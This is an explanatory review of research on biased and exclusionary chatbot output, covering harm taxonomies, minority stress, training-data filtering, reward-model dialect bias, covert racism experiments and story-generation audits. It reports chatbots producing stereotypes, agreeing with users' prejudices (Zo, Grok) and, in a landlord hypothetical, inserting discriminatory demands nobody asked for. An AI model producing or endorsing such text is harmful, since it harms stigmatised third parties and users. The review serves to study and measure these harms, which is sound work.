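# Discriminatory and exclusionary language from AI chatbots: effects on users' mental health, on third parties and on social inequality

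## What counts as discriminatory or exclusionary output, and whom it reaches

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. The chatbots in wide use today run on large language models, which learn to predict the next word from enormous collections of text and are then trained further in how to answer people. People ask them for advice, have them draft letters, and talk to them when lonely or unwell. *Discriminatory output* is model text that demeans, stereotypes or disfavours people because of a group they belong to. *Exclusionary output* is model text that treats one group as the norm and omits, misnames or poorly serves others, often without any insult. Describing these outputs and their effects requires terms from both computer science, which has listed kinds of such text and the harm it may do, and psychology, which has studied for much longer how prejudice affects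 the people who live with it.

### Kinds of output

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021), published about a year before ChatGPT's release, lists 21 risks and groups four of them as discrimination, exclusion and toxicity.

*Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination* covers text that ties a trait to a social identity in a harmful way. For example, in earlier tests of OpenAI's GPT-3, researchers supplied the opening of a bar joke about two Muslims, and the model continued it with a shooting. *Exclusionary norms* covers less overt harm. If a model says that a family is a man and a woman who marry and have children, it insults nobody but leaves out single parents, same-sex couples, unmarried parents and couples without children. The phrase "women doctors" similarly implies that doctors are men by default.

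*Toxic language*, the category most people would think of first, includes insults, threats, attacks on someone's identity and incitement to violence, but also plain profanity. The remaining category, *lower performance for some languages and social groups*, covers cases where the model is less useful to some people than to others. In an invented example, a model asked in Czech whether dolphins are fish or mammals replies that it does not know, but it answers the same question properly in English. Performance can also differ by topic (such as Kurdish history compared with US history) or, within one language, by dialect, class, age or speech impairment.

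Exclusionary norms are easy to confuse with lower performance. If a system that sorts faces into men and women makes more mistakes with some women than with others, its performance is lower for those women. The same system imposes an exclusionary norm on non-binary people, because it has no correct category for them.

A single reply doesn't always show whether a chatbot's output is discriminatory. In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) distinguish *instance harm*, which is present in a single output such as a slur, from *distributional harm*, which appears only in the aggregate. They give the example "he was a doctor", which is harmless by itself but may not be if a model makes nearly every doctor a man. A user who sees only one conversation is unlikely to notice distributional harm.

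*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) took a revised version of Weidinger's list as its starting point and collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks into a public database, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. Where Weidinger and colleagues had four categories, its domain for discrimination and toxicity has three subdomains: unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, exposure to toxic content, and unequal performance across groups. Exclusion no longer has its own heading, and most of its content now falls under misrepresentation. Toxic content now also includes pornography, extremism and advice on illegal acts, much of which is aimed at no particular group. Deliberate misuse belongs to a separate domain, on malicious actors. So a chatbot insulting someone unprompted and a person using a chatbot to harass a colleague would probably be classified in different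 domains, even if the victims read the same words.

This simplification makes sense in a catalogue of every AI risk, but the older list is better for this subject because people overlook exclusion that involves no insult.

Slattery and colleagues also coded the cause given for each risk in the source frameworks. Of the entries on unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, 71% attribute the risk to the AI system and 13% to people, while 78% describe it as unintentional. These percentages show how experts write about the problem, not how often incidents occur. The team also concedes that many risks arise from the interaction between a person and a system and can't be attributed wholly to either.

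### Kinds of harm

The lists above sort text. Another set of distinctions sorts what the text may do to people.

*Representational harm* comes from how a group is portrayed, and it damages the group's social standing (*Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, 2026). *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) cites an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returned pictures of Black women. *Allocational harm* affects who gets tangible goods, such as a loan, an interview or a flat. Weidinger and colleagues describe an Amazon recruiting model that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", because it had learned from the company's past hiring. *Quality-of-service harm* affects people for whom a product works less well. In one comparison of speech recognition systems, the word error rate was 0.35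 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Some users of such systems reported changing how they speak to get a usable result.

One kind of harm can lead to another. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), models perform worse for speakers of non-standard dialects in tasks from translation to conversation, and this may lead to a gap in wages once employers build such models into work. The effect on wages is a forecast, and none of the 17 test sets for language models that Rauh and colleagues examined directly measured an unequal allocation of resources or opportunities.

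Researchers usually divide representational harm into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has defined these loosely and has used "harm" sometimes for what a system produces and sometimes for the effects. To separate the two, they borrow the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what someone does in saying something and what happens as a result. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, and getting the salt is a result of that request. Similarly, a sentence that calls a group deviant is distinct from its effect on readers.

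By their definitions, a stereotyping sentence presents the members of a group as sharing a trait that distinguishes them from others, and treats that trait as a mark of real membership. A demeaning sentence presents the group as different and inferior, without claiming anything about who truly belongs to it. An erasing sentence denies differences that matter, for instance by asserting that bisexuality does not exist.

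Separating text from effect is valuable because many tests observe only the text and leave the effect to inference. But Corvi and colleagues blur the distinction when they count the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy as an effect that occurs the moment a system generates the text. On that view, a stereotype does harm even if nobody ever reads it, and no experiment could disprove this. They separately list changes in what readers believe or feel, which researchers can look for.

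### User, third party, bystander

Rauh and colleagues name four possible recipients of harm: the subject of the text, its reader, its apparent author, and society at large. With chatbots, it also helps to distinguish three audiences. The *user* types the request and reads the reply. A *third party* is a person or group that doesn't use the chatbot but is described in the text or receives it. *Bystanders* come across the text in public, for example in a forum or a screenshot.

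A user who receives discriminatory output can object, rephrase the request or close the window. A third party often doesn't know a chatbot was involved, and can be harmed without reading the text because it may change how someone else treats them. Bystanders see the text without the request that produced it.

Early tests covered these audiences unevenly. Of the 17 test sets, 14 addressed harm to the people the text was about, and only four addressed harm to the reader. Rauh and colleagues suggest one reason is that the same output may hurt some readers and not others, and a tester seldom knows who the reader will be.

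### Terms from psychology

The sociologist Erving Goffman defined *stigma* in 1963 as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting". Later accounts add a social process. In Link and Phelan's model, which *Public knowledge, stigma, and social acceptance toward mental illness* summarises, stigma exists when labelling, stereotyping, separation, loss of status and discrimination occur together and one side holds more power. *Public stigma* is the stigmatising beliefs and behaviour of the general population, while *self-stigma* occurs when people apply those beliefs to themselves. In Corrigan's account, as described in *Measuring the paradox of self-stigma*, a person first becomes aware of a stereotype, then agrees with it, and then applies it to themselves. Harm occurs only at the last step, which many people never reach. *Experiences of mental illness stigma, prejudice and discrimination*, a review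 of questionnaires, lists righteous anger and no observable response among other reactions to stigma.

A *microaggression* is a brief slight, often unintended, that conveys a negative message about someone's group. A typical example is complimenting a native speaker with a foreign-sounding name on their good English.

*Stereotype threat* is a proposed effect in which awareness of a negative stereotype about one's group causes strain that worsens performance, for example in an exam.

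*Collective self-esteem* is how much a person values the group they belong to and how much they believe others value it. It can differ from ordinary self-esteem, since a person may think well of themselves and still believe that the world despises people like them.

*Minority stress* is an account of how prejudice becomes chronic strain. Meyer (2003), in *Prejudice, Social Stress, and Mental Health in Lesbian, Gay, and Bisexual Populations*, pooled earlier studies, found more mental disorder among lesbian, gay and bisexual people than among heterosexuals, and proposed a hostile social environment as the explanation. The strain adds to the stress that everyone has, lasts because the social arrangements behind it last, and originates outside the individual. *Sexual Minority Status, Anxiety–Depression, and Academic Outcomes*, a study of Italian students, describes Meyer's distinction between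 *distal* stressors, such as an act of prejudice, and *proximal* ones, which work through a person's own thoughts and feelings. Proximal stressors include expecting rejection, hiding one's identity, and turning the prejudice on oneself. Frost and Meyer (2023), in *Minority stress theory*, note that researchers have since applied the model to gender minorities as well. A hostile chatbot reply would count in this model as one distal event among many. The theory gives a reason to study whether such events accumulate, but it does not establish that they do.

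### A landlord, an applicant and a draft

Suppose a landlord pastes a flat applicant's message into a chatbot and asks for a reply. The applicant has a steady job and good references, and mentions in passing that she has bipolar disorder. The chatbot writes a reply that thanks her warmly, but it also adds two things the landlord didn't ask for, a request for a doctor's letter confirming that she poses no danger to the neighbours and a proposal for a larger deposit.

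The draft shows *covert bias*, which appears only in choices and associations, and no sentence in it insults her. *Overt bias*, by contrast, states something openly about a named group. The draft's underlying assumption is a familiar public stigma. People often misperceive those with mental disorders as unpredictable and violent, according to *Longitudinal impact of stigma resistance on mental health*, and housing is one of the areas where they are treated unequally as a result.

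The landlord is the user, and the draft contains nothing against landlords. He may delete the offending lines and forget them, or he may take them for ordinary prudence and start worrying about something that hadn't worried him before. If he signs and sends the letter, it will appear that he wrote it and that the prejudice is his.

The applicant is the third party. If she receives the letter, she reads a description of herself as a hazard, which is representational harm. If she cannot pay the larger deposit, she also loses the flat, which is allocational harm. She could also lose it without seeing any text, if the draft leads the landlord to pick someone else. Other people with the same diagnosis are third parties in a weaker sense, because the draft relies on a belief about all of them.

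If the landlord posts his letter in a landlords' forum as a useful template, it also reaches bystanders. Some readers will copy it. Another, who has bipolar disorder and has told nobody, learns what to expect from disclosure by reading a letter addressed to somebody else. In Meyer's terms, that reader now has an expectation of rejection and a motive for concealment.

Suppose instead that the applicant is the user. She asks a chatbot to help with her application, and it recommends leaving out her diagnosis because a landlord would have good reason to fear for the building. She reads the text directly, and she has not yet lost a flat to anyone else. The main concern is how the reply could lead to self-stigma. She surely knows the stereotype already, but it is unclear whether a calm, helpful-sounding reply moves her towards agreeing with it or just makes her angry. The advice itself might be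 sound, since landlords do discriminate and a friend might also recommend leaving the diagnosis out. The stigma lies in the reason given, that the landlord's fear would be justified.

### Where the definitions are in dispute

As the applicant's case suggests, deciding what counts as discriminatory often requires judgements that no definition settles. One difficulty is distinguishing offence from harm. Weidinger and colleagues include "justified offense" among the potential harms, which leaves open who decides whether offence is justified, and they acknowledge that there is no single agreed definition of toxic speech. A sentence can offend people without doing them lasting harm, while a polite one can lead to someone losing a flat. Counts of offensive sentences are therefore a poor measure of harm, because they can overstate or understate it.

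It is harder to decide whether accuracy matters. Some would say that a generalisation that is true on average is not a stereotype. Weidinger and colleagues see a real trade-off here. A guess that someone called Ludwig is male and Western will usually be right, and a model that refused all such guesses would be less useful, but the guesses also establish who counts as normal. For Corvi and colleagues, a stereotype need not be false or negative, so praise can stereotype too, as in the notion that some minority is naturally hard-working. The landlord's draft relies on a stereotype on either view. *The Effects of Immersive Virtual Reality in Reducing Public Stigma* lists violence and danger among the "negative but inaccurate" assumptions people make about mental illness. A landlord would learn little about one applicant with good references even from a correct group average.

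Groups differ over which words are acceptable, so what counts as discriminatory depends partly on who decides. It also depends on who is speaking. Some former slurs are now everyday self-descriptions, while others are still acceptable only when members of the group use them. Prejudice also varies by place, and a research team outside India may not recognise how caste shapes discrimination there. Weidinger and colleagues treat the people affected as the experts, which is reasonable, but members of a group also disagree with one another. Tailoring each reply to the reader's identity would not solve this, because the system would have to ask for that identity or guess it, and the guess could itself be a stereotype.

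## How models come to produce such language

A chatbot may draft a message asking a prospective tenant with bipolar disorder for a doctor's letter, even though no developer instructed it to. The cause may lie in the text it learned from, the filters developers applied to that text, its later training in how to answer people, or the conversation itself.

### Learning to predict the next word

In the first and longest stage of training, a model works through passages of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After a very large number of such adjustments, the model's probabilities come close to the frequencies in the text.

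Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences that begin "The nurse said that", of which 880 continue with "she" and 120 with "he". The best prediction for the next word is 88% "she" and 12% "he". None of these sentences insults anybody, and they may reflect the actual make-up of the profession. A chatbot that picks words in these proportions will refer to about 88 of every 100 nurses as "she". If it always picks the most likely word instead, it will refer to all 100 as "she", a greater imbalance than in the text.

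Language models generalise from their training text, so a word such as "bipolar" takes on associations from sentences about different subjects. If newspapers mostly mention a diagnosis when someone who has it commits a crime, a model may link the diagnosis with danger even if every article is accurate.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, looked for such associations in C4, a collection of web pages from 2019 on which Google trained its model T5. They counted the positive and negative words in every paragraph that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". Positive words made up 73.2% of this count in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" and 65.7% in those that mentioned "Arab". They then put 294,000 questions to a question-answering model built on T5. Each question required a choice between people of two ethnicities, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman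 was a bad driver. The model's answers tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arab people, the same direction as in C4.

That match is suggestive, but Dodge and colleagues did not train a second model on altered text to see whether its answers changed, and they say they have not shown a causal link. They also found that the gap was 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles, while articles from Al Jazeera had none. So a developer could in principle reduce one bias by choosing different websites, though doing this for many biases at once looks very hard.

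A model also learns about a group from people outside it, including people who imitate it. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, studied this for African American English (also called African American Language or African American Vernacular English), a dialect with its own grammatical rules that many, but not all, African Americans speak. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics read texts from C4 that a classifier had flagged as being in the dialect. Of the texts in the filtered collection that did have its features, they judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others came from companies' social media accounts using the dialect for marketing. About 12% of the flagged documents shared phrases with hip-hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but a poor guide to how people talk to a doctor or a landlord.

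### What filters remove

Developers filter web text before training models on it, partly to keep abuse out. The web dataset C4 excludes every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words compiled for a search engine's autocomplete. This rule removed about 30 million of 395 million documents.

The audit by Dodge and colleagues remains the clearest account of what filtering by a word list removes, though it is now mainly of historical interest. They sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic, and only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identities they checked, mentions of sexual orientations had the strongest link with removal. When they read a small sample of removed pages, they found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned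 "gay". Several of the pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most pages in that sample, however, were the kind the filter's makers wanted to remove.

The disparities were larger for dialect. The list removed 42% of the documents that a classifier assigned to African American English and 32% of those it assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those it assigned to white-aligned English. The classifier assigned only 0.07% of the documents left in C4 to African American English.

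The 42% figure is uncertain because the classifier was trained on tweets and does badly on web pages. Deas and colleagues had their native speakers check its work, and they found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier was barely sure about and 23% of those it was surest about. Many of the flagged pages were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% is therefore the rate for pages that the classifier flagged, and the rate for pages that speakers of the dialect wrote is unknown. The word list probably does remove the dialect disproportionately, though. Using a different tool that looks for grammatical constructions, Deas and colleagues found that the list had made every construction they measured rarer.

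Newer filters are mostly models that score a page for quality or toxicity, and they seem to have the same tendency. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish their training text, so this evidence comes from open collections, some of which were built to imitate commercial ones.

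Filtering training data with a word list removes much hateful and stereotyped text. But it also removes ordinary writing by and about minorities, such as pages about gay couples' mortgages, and losing that text could make the model worse. Word lists also don't catch prejudice in polite language, so an article arguing that some group is naturally suited to manual work can get through.

### Post-training and what raters notice

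After this training, a model continues text well but is not yet good at answering people. In post-training, people typically compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. Developers often train a separate *reward model* to predict these preferences, then adjust the chatbot to make it more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

This method's weakness is that it mainly corrects what raters notice, such as insults. A rater who reads a single reply suggesting that someone train as a cook would see nothing wrong with it, even if the chatbot suggests cooking far more often to speakers of one dialect than to speakers of another. Such a pattern is a distributional harm as Rauh and colleagues define the term.

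Reward models can also be biased. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 of them on 1,843 comparisons for which the preferred reply was known, both in mainstream English and in a rule-based translation into African American English. The models' accuracy in picking the preferred reply was 4 percentage points lower on average in the translated version, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a question about where to have a sick dog put down was in mainstream English, the reward model scored a sympathetic reply that recommended seeing a vet higher than a flat refusal to help. It scored the refusal higher when the text was in African American English.

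All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream versions of the replies, even when the prompt was in the dialect. The translation rules can produce stilted text, which may explain some of this difference. Results on tweets and transcribed speech from real speakers were mixed, and slightly more models gave the higher score to the dialect than to the mainstream version. It is also unclear whether a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American English speakers found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

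### The dialect experiment

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that post-training can hide a prejudice without removing it. The researchers adapted the *matched guise*, an old method from linguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Earlier matched-guise studies had found that Americans attach racial stereotypes to speakers of African American English without being told anyone's race.

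Hofmann and colleagues replaced the listeners with language models and the recordings with tweets. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be", which never mentioned race, and recorded the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. A second test used unrelated tweets in the two dialects. This is less controlled but closer to real life, since people who speak differently often also talk about different things. The two tests gave similar results.

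For each adjective, they calculated a score:

score = average over all pairs of log [ p(trait | African American English) / p(trait | Standard American English) ]

A positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English, a negative score means the reverse, and zero means no difference.

In an invented example with two pairs of tweets, a model gives "lazy" a probability of 3% after the first tweet in African American English and 2% after its translation. The ratio is 1.5, and its natural logarithm is about 0.41. For the second pair, the probabilities are 1% and 1.25%, so the ratio is 0.8 and its logarithm is about −0.22. The two logarithms average roughly 0.09, so the dialect makes "lazy" about 10% more likely. Nobody could detect a shift of that size from a single reply, but it could matter a great deal to a company that screens thousands of applicants.

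#### Adjectives

The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans picked the five words that best described various ethnic groups. For GPT-4, the five adjectives most strongly tied to African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked openly about Black people instead, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

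The human studies also included ratings of how favourable each word is, from −2 to +2. Gupta reports in *ChatGPT and other AI tools are full of hidden racial biases* that ChatGPT's words averaged 1.3 when the question was about Black people and −1.2 when it was about a speaker of the dialect. The words people chose for Black Americans averaged about −1 in 1933 and slightly above zero in 2012.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans ever recorded in experiments. The recorded results support this, but the human and model stereotypes were measured differently. People in those studies described a named group, while the models described the writer of a tweet. People also judge speakers of African American English harshly. In one experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners rated a Black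 speaker giving an alibi as more criminal and less trustworthy when he used the dialect. It would be fairer to have people today judge the same tweets, and they might not do much better than the models.

The researchers also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard English did not explain the result. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for the immediate future or leaving out "is", each evoked the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

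#### Jobs and criminal judgments

The same method can be used with occupations instead of adjectives. Across 84 occupations, the average score was −0.046, so the models were slightly less likely to associate a speaker of African American English with a job. They associated the dialect most with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian, and least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist.

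Occupations that the models associated more strongly with the dialect tended to be less prestigious, although the strength of the association accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in prestige. According to the article, the trend held for every model, though less clearly for GPT-3.5. But in a table in the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the GPT-3.5 trend is not statistically significant, so it is safer to claim the trend only for the other models tested.

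The models then decided two hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant that had nothing to do with any crime. In the first, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. In the second, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models had to choose between a life sentence and a death sentence. They chose death for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of Standard American English.

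The trials show that changing only the dialect, and not the meaning, changed these models' decisions in the same direction as familiar human discrimination. But no court decides cases the way the models did in these trials, and the percentages don't predict what would happen in a court that used a chatbot. A model with a full case file might or might not give the dialect much less weight.

#### What human feedback changed

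Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. They measured the strength of a stereotype as the average score of the adjectives that Americans applied to African Americans in 1933, minus the average score of the other adjectives. When the question explicitly mentioned Black people, this measure fell from 0.135 in GPT-3 to −0.119 in GPT-3.5, a slight reversal of the stereotype. When only the dialect hinted at race, it rose from 0.153 to 0.187, a change small enough to be due to chance.

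The article's statistical test doesn't support the conclusion that post-training makes covert racism worse. People sometimes interpret the results that way, and the article includes a statement that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice. But the gap between overt and covert bias widened because overt bias decreased. The test used only nine prompts and one pair of models, so it can't rule out a modest change in covert bias in either direction.

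The researchers' explanation is that developers know about overt racism and train against it, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, Kalluri compares the companies' approach to "whack-a-mole" because they improve on whatever critics have already pointed out.

Work on Meta's Llama models supports part of this. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares two versions of Llama 3 70B that learned from the same text and differ only in post-training, a cleaner comparison than GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. Post-training cut the rate of explicit racial bias from 49.6% to 8.13% but increased implicit bias, measured by a word-association task. But when the researchers replaced the words "black" and "white" with names typical of each race, the post-trained model was less likely to show implicit bias. They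 suggest that it had been treating the two words as colours and so did not use what it had learned about race. If so, some covert bias occurs because the model fails to recognise that race is involved, and might be easier to fix than a deep-seated prejudice. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) follows two much smaller Llama models through post-training and finds that explicit bias fell steadily while implicit bias hardly changed.

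### Newer models

The newest model in the *Nature* study was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, several generations behind what people use now. Later tests still find problems, though less dramatic ones.

The closest to a repeat is *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, by Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026). They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets with three models from 2024: a small Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. They mainly had each model rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, instead of measuring the probabilities of adjectives. As before, Standard American English got better ratings on positive traits and African American English got worse ratings on negative ones. They report the gaps as effect sizes in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated each tweet separately, most gaps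 were small to medium. The gap for being articulate was about 0.6 to 0.7 in all three models, while the gap for determination was negligible.

The researchers asked about the content of the tweet, and a model may rate a text as less coherent only because the text is harder for it to process. Some of these ratings may therefore not reflect prejudice about people, though this explanation is less convincing for ratings of rudeness.

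In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1, on stereotypes about caste, race, religion and other traits. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products. Their main claim is that models resist stereotypes when a question is obviously a test of bias and reproduce them when it isn't, but their own scores fit this poorly. For example, when GPT-5.4-mini agreed to make an openly discriminatory choice, it chose the stereotypical option every time, but its score on the less obvious sentence-completion task was close to neutral.

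Their finding about refusals is more convincing. When asked to fill a blank with the name of a racial group, the models refused 13.6% of the time if the description was negative, but only 3.4% of the time if it was positive. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. This pattern would be expected if raters object to insults but accept compliments, although complimenting only one group can imply that the others lack the quality being praised.

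When the models did answer, they nearly always chose the stereotypical group, but this result is harder to interpret. For example, the historically correct answer to one question, about which caste "was considered pure and sacred", is Brahmin, and a model can give that answer without endorsing the belief.

*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a clearer case of stereotyping through praise. When asked to use the dialect, three models from 2024 produced text full of stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing. The tone was extremely positive throughout, so a filter for hostility would not flag the text.

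The dialect retest and the audit by Kumar and colleagues leave open how the largest current chatbots treat speakers of African American English. The retest used older models, and the audit tested foreign and regional accents but not this dialect.

#### Stereotypes about Jews

Israeli researchers Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead found a similar pattern for Jewish people in a study published in *American Psychologist*. Jeffay (2026) describes their method in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*. The researchers had ChatGPT list 126 typically Jewish names and 126 non-Jewish ones, then write a 100-word biography for each, with good and bad traits, a home and an occupation. They removed the names and every reference to religion, and asked a different model to rate the characters.

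The characters who originally had Jewish names came across as more competent, privileged, dominant and self-controlled, but less warm and likeable. American readers rated the same biographies similarly, which means that the stereotype was in the biographies themselves and did not come just from the model that rated them. When asked for fictional characters who matched each profile, the AI proposed Hannibal Lecter and Michael Corleone for the "Jewish" profile and Charlie Brown and Marge Simpson for the other.

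Some of the difference in privilege could be due to class rather than to the names being Jewish. Jeffay gives Ethan Katz and Gabriel Horowitz as examples of the Jewish names, and Tyler Johnson and Kyle White as examples of the others. An American reader might associate Tyler and Kyle with a different social class, and a model might too. It is less clear how class would explain the coldness.

The study is dated June 2026 but tested GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek and Mistral, so it provides little evidence about the newest systems. It is good evidence that a stereotype can survive post-training in a form that raters would miss, because no single biography of a clever, reserved lawyer is objectionable. The study also shows the limits of counting positive words, as Dodge and colleagues did. "Jewish" scored well in their count, and words such as "successful" would raise its score, but the old antisemitic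 stereotype is of people who are both successful and cold.

### The conversation itself

The steps described so far take place before a conversation begins. During a conversation, the model predicts each word from all the text it is given, including the operator's instructions, any documents the system has fetched, and what the user has written so far. The same model can therefore produce bigoted language in some conversations and not in others.

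*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a chatbot can fail. In the *instigator* effect, the chatbot produces harmful content itself. The paper names this effect after Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 because of its offensive posts. In the *yea-sayer* effect, the chatbot agrees with a user's harmful content or otherwise responds poorly to it. The paper names this effect after ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' statements back on them without understanding them.

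Zo, a later Microsoft chatbot, has been cited as an example of a yea-sayer, a system that agrees with offensive statements. When a researcher wrote that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo replied with two words of exasperation about women and a sad face. The starkest example is the reply "I agree with you!", which seems friendly on its own but is offensive as an answer to the message before it.

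Chatbots that produce offensive language themselves (instigators) and those that agree with users' offensive language (yea-sayers) need different remedies. Dinan and colleagues report that a chatbot trained on cleaner data produced less offensive text but still responded badly to abusive messages. A check that reads only the chatbot's replies can catch an instigator but miss a yea-sayer, which is one reason some guardrail models, the separate classifiers that block harmful text, also read the user's message. In one study, changing the subject was the best way to stop users from repeating abuse, but a chatbot that responds to a racist remark by asking about the weather may seem to have accepted it.

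These examples come from chatbots that predate ChatGPT, and a leading chatbot in 2026 is unlikely to answer a crude remark about women as Zo did. But a chatbot can also agree with a prejudice in less obvious ways. Suppose the landlord asks for help wording a request that an applicant with bipolar disorder prove she is safe to live near. A chatbot that writes the letter accepts his premise that her diagnosis may make her dangerous, without adding any prejudice of its own. Post-training may encourage this, since it rewards helpfulness, and a rater who shares the landlord's assumption would probably prefer the letter to an objection. The older examples don't show how often current chatbots accept such premises.

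A *persona*, an instruction to speak as a particular character, also changes the output. Dinan and colleagues describe experiments with two early chatbots, BlenderBot and DialoGPT, in which the assigned persona affected how much harmful text they produced. Personas from historically marginalised groups could reduce it. Such personas could still lead to caricature, as happened when the 2024 models were asked to write in African American English, because a caricature need not be hostile.

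How users write can also affect the replies they get. In another early experiment that Dinan and colleagues cite, messages in African American English drew more offensive replies. Unlike in the matched-guise finding, here the person who writes in the dialect also reads the reply.

The layout of a request can also affect how much bias a model shows. Kondapally and colleagues had models rate tweets one at a time, then put both versions of a tweet into the same prompt. With both versions together, the gaps between the dialects mostly grew, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect size rose by about half. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama. A plausible reason is that a request to compare two texts leads the model to look for a difference, and the dialect is the only real one. An employer who asks a chatbot to rank applicants sets up this kind of comparison, so tests that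 show a model one text at a time may underestimate the bias that matters most in practice.

Naming the dialects in the prompt widened the side-by-side gaps further for two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models were more positive when race was explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues asked models about Black people in general, without a tweet to judge, whereas Kondapally and colleagues had them judge tweets labelled by dialect.

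Finally, many chatbots now search the web or read recent posts before they answer, and whatever they fetch becomes part of the context. In an early example from Dinan and colleagues, a chatbot called Alana read out a *Washington Post* article that described Santa Claus as definitely dead, which was acceptable in a newspaper but unsuitable for a child. The results are worse when a chatbot fetches hostile posts, especially if the operator has also told it to match the tone of what it reads. xAI cited such an instruction as part of its explanation for the antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok in July 2025. An operator can delete an instruction like that within minutes, but doing so doesn't remove the associations that the model learned from its training text.

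## Exclusion without insult: omission, default assumptions and poorer replies

A chatbot can exclude people without using hostile words, for instance by giving typically white names to nearly all the gifted students in its stories. Such distributional harm becomes visible only across many responses, so much of the evidence comes from researchers who ask models for many short stories and count who appears in them.

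### Who appears, and in what role

In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 stories from five 2023 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. The prompts asked for stories of at most 100 words about Americans in class, at work, or with partners, friends and siblings. None of the prompts mentioned race, gender or sexuality. Half of them specified no power difference between characters, such as a prompt for a story about a student who excels in science. The other half paired a dominant character with a subordinate one, such as a star student who mentors a struggling student.

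The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and titles. They inferred race from first names, mainly using the records of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their own race. About 75% of the voters called Sarah are white, so a character called Sarah counted as three-quarters of a white character. The voter file has no separate categories for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, and for those the team relied on names in Wikipedia, which is a rougher guide. They then calculated two ratios:

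representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the US population

subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate characters / group's share of dominant characters

A representation ratio below 1 means that a group makes up a smaller share of the characters than of the population. In the neutral stories, the median ratios for racial minorities ranged from 0.22 to 0.66, while white characters made up 71% to 84% of the total, depending on the model and setting. Characters with non-binary pronouns made up less than 0.5% of the total in every model except GPT-3.5. Fewer than 3% of the love stories were about anything other than a man and a woman.

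Minority characters appeared far more often when the story included someone who needed help. In the classroom stories, Maria was the star student 364 times and the struggling student 13,580 times, a subordination ratio of about 37. John was the star student 5,239 times and the struggling student 3,005 times, a ratio of about 0.6.

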